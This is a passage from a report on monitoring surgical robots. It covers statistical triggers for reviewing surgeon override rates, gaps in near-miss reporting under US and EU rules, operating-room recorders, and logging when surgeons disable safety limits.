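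No single override rate is right for every hospital, so a sudden change is a better trigger for a review. A hospital with 200 operations a quarter and a usual override rate of 3% can expect six overrides. Twelve or more would occur by chance in about 2% of quarters, and none at all in about 0.2%, so either result is reason for a review. Guzman and colleagues recommend continuous surveillance with a clear procedure for escalating problems. In the margin of their draft, co-author Daniel Hashimoto asks whether "continuous" means constant or periodic, and a clause would have to specify which.

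Near misses need their own reporting duty. Under US rules, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, so if a surgeon stops the robot just before it clips the wrong duct, the hospital need not report it. The manufacturer might argue that a robot with a stated accuracy of 98% has not malfunctioned when it makes one of the expected errors. EU rules go further by requiring manufacturers to report incidents that might have led to serious harm, but the manufacturer first has to hear about them.

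Existing reports are also incomplete. The Gray Sheet's *Regulatory News In Brief* (2013) mentions a review of court records and media coverage that found several robotic-surgery events missing from the FDA's public records. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, a French survey, describes a culture of secrecy about what goes wrong during operations and says staff underuse reporting tools. Guzman and colleagues add that when a robot's hardware and software come from different companies, it can be unclear which company must report.

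The reports that do arrive are hard to count. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) had to build a language-processing tool to analyse 14 years of reports. A form with fixed fields for who had control, who objected and who was right would avoid much of that work.

Recorders can catch near misses that nobody reports. Siegel and colleagues review a study of 131 keyhole operations in which a recorder picked up near misses with the needle used to inflate the abdomen. But *The OR black box in urology* cites first-year recorder data with a median of 20 errors per operation, and no committee could investigate that many. A drafter could therefore define a near miss narrowly, as a stop, refusal or override after which a check showed that the next step would have injured the patient.

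The log should also show how often surgeons disable a limit, how long it stays off, who agreed to this, and whether anyone confirmed it was back on. If many surgeons switch off the same limit, the manufacturer has probably set it too tightly. If only one surgeon does, the hospital should watch some of that surgeon's operations before deciding whether the limit or the surgeon is at fault.
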